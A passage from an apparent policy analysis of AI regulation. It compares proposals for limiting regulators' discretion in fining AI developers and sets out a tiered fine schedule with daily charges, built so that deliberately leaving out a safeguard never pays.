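Regulators need some discretion to deal with unusual cases, but discretion makes fines harder to predict. Anthropic's framework suggests limiting that discretion by allowing an agency to act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of a model's risk. The agency might also have to seek remedies through a court and would have to treat equally capable models alike. ARI would similarly tie enforcement to criteria in the statute. Both organizations want to prevent arbitrary or excessive use of government power, though a fixed list may not cover a danger nobody foresaw.

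Publishing a range for each tier, with examples, would make fines more predictable. The minimum in each range matters as much as the maximum. If regulators could fine severe violations anywhere between €200 million and €300 million, company A might expect to be fined €200 million. With a 70% chance of detection, it would then expect to gain €10 million from the severe violation that the maximum fine would deter.

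The table shows a schedule for large developers that avoids this, with a cap of €400 million and the original detection rates. Amounts are in millions of euros and, except for filing errors, apply to deliberate violations.

| Violation | Fine | Time to correct without a fine | Daily charge until corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing error that hid no missing safeguard | up to 5 | 30 days from discovery | 0.1, after 30 days |
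| Minor safeguard missing | 110–150 | none | 1 |
| Safeguard against a catastrophe missing | 340–400 | none | 10 |

Even if the regulator always chose the lowest fine in the range, neither A nor B would profit from leaving out a safeguard. The regulator could distinguish between violations within each tier, and it could reduce fines for honest mistakes without changing what a company expects to pay for a deliberate violation. A company with more to gain than B would need a higher minimum, so the regulator should review the amounts as the industry's revenue grows.
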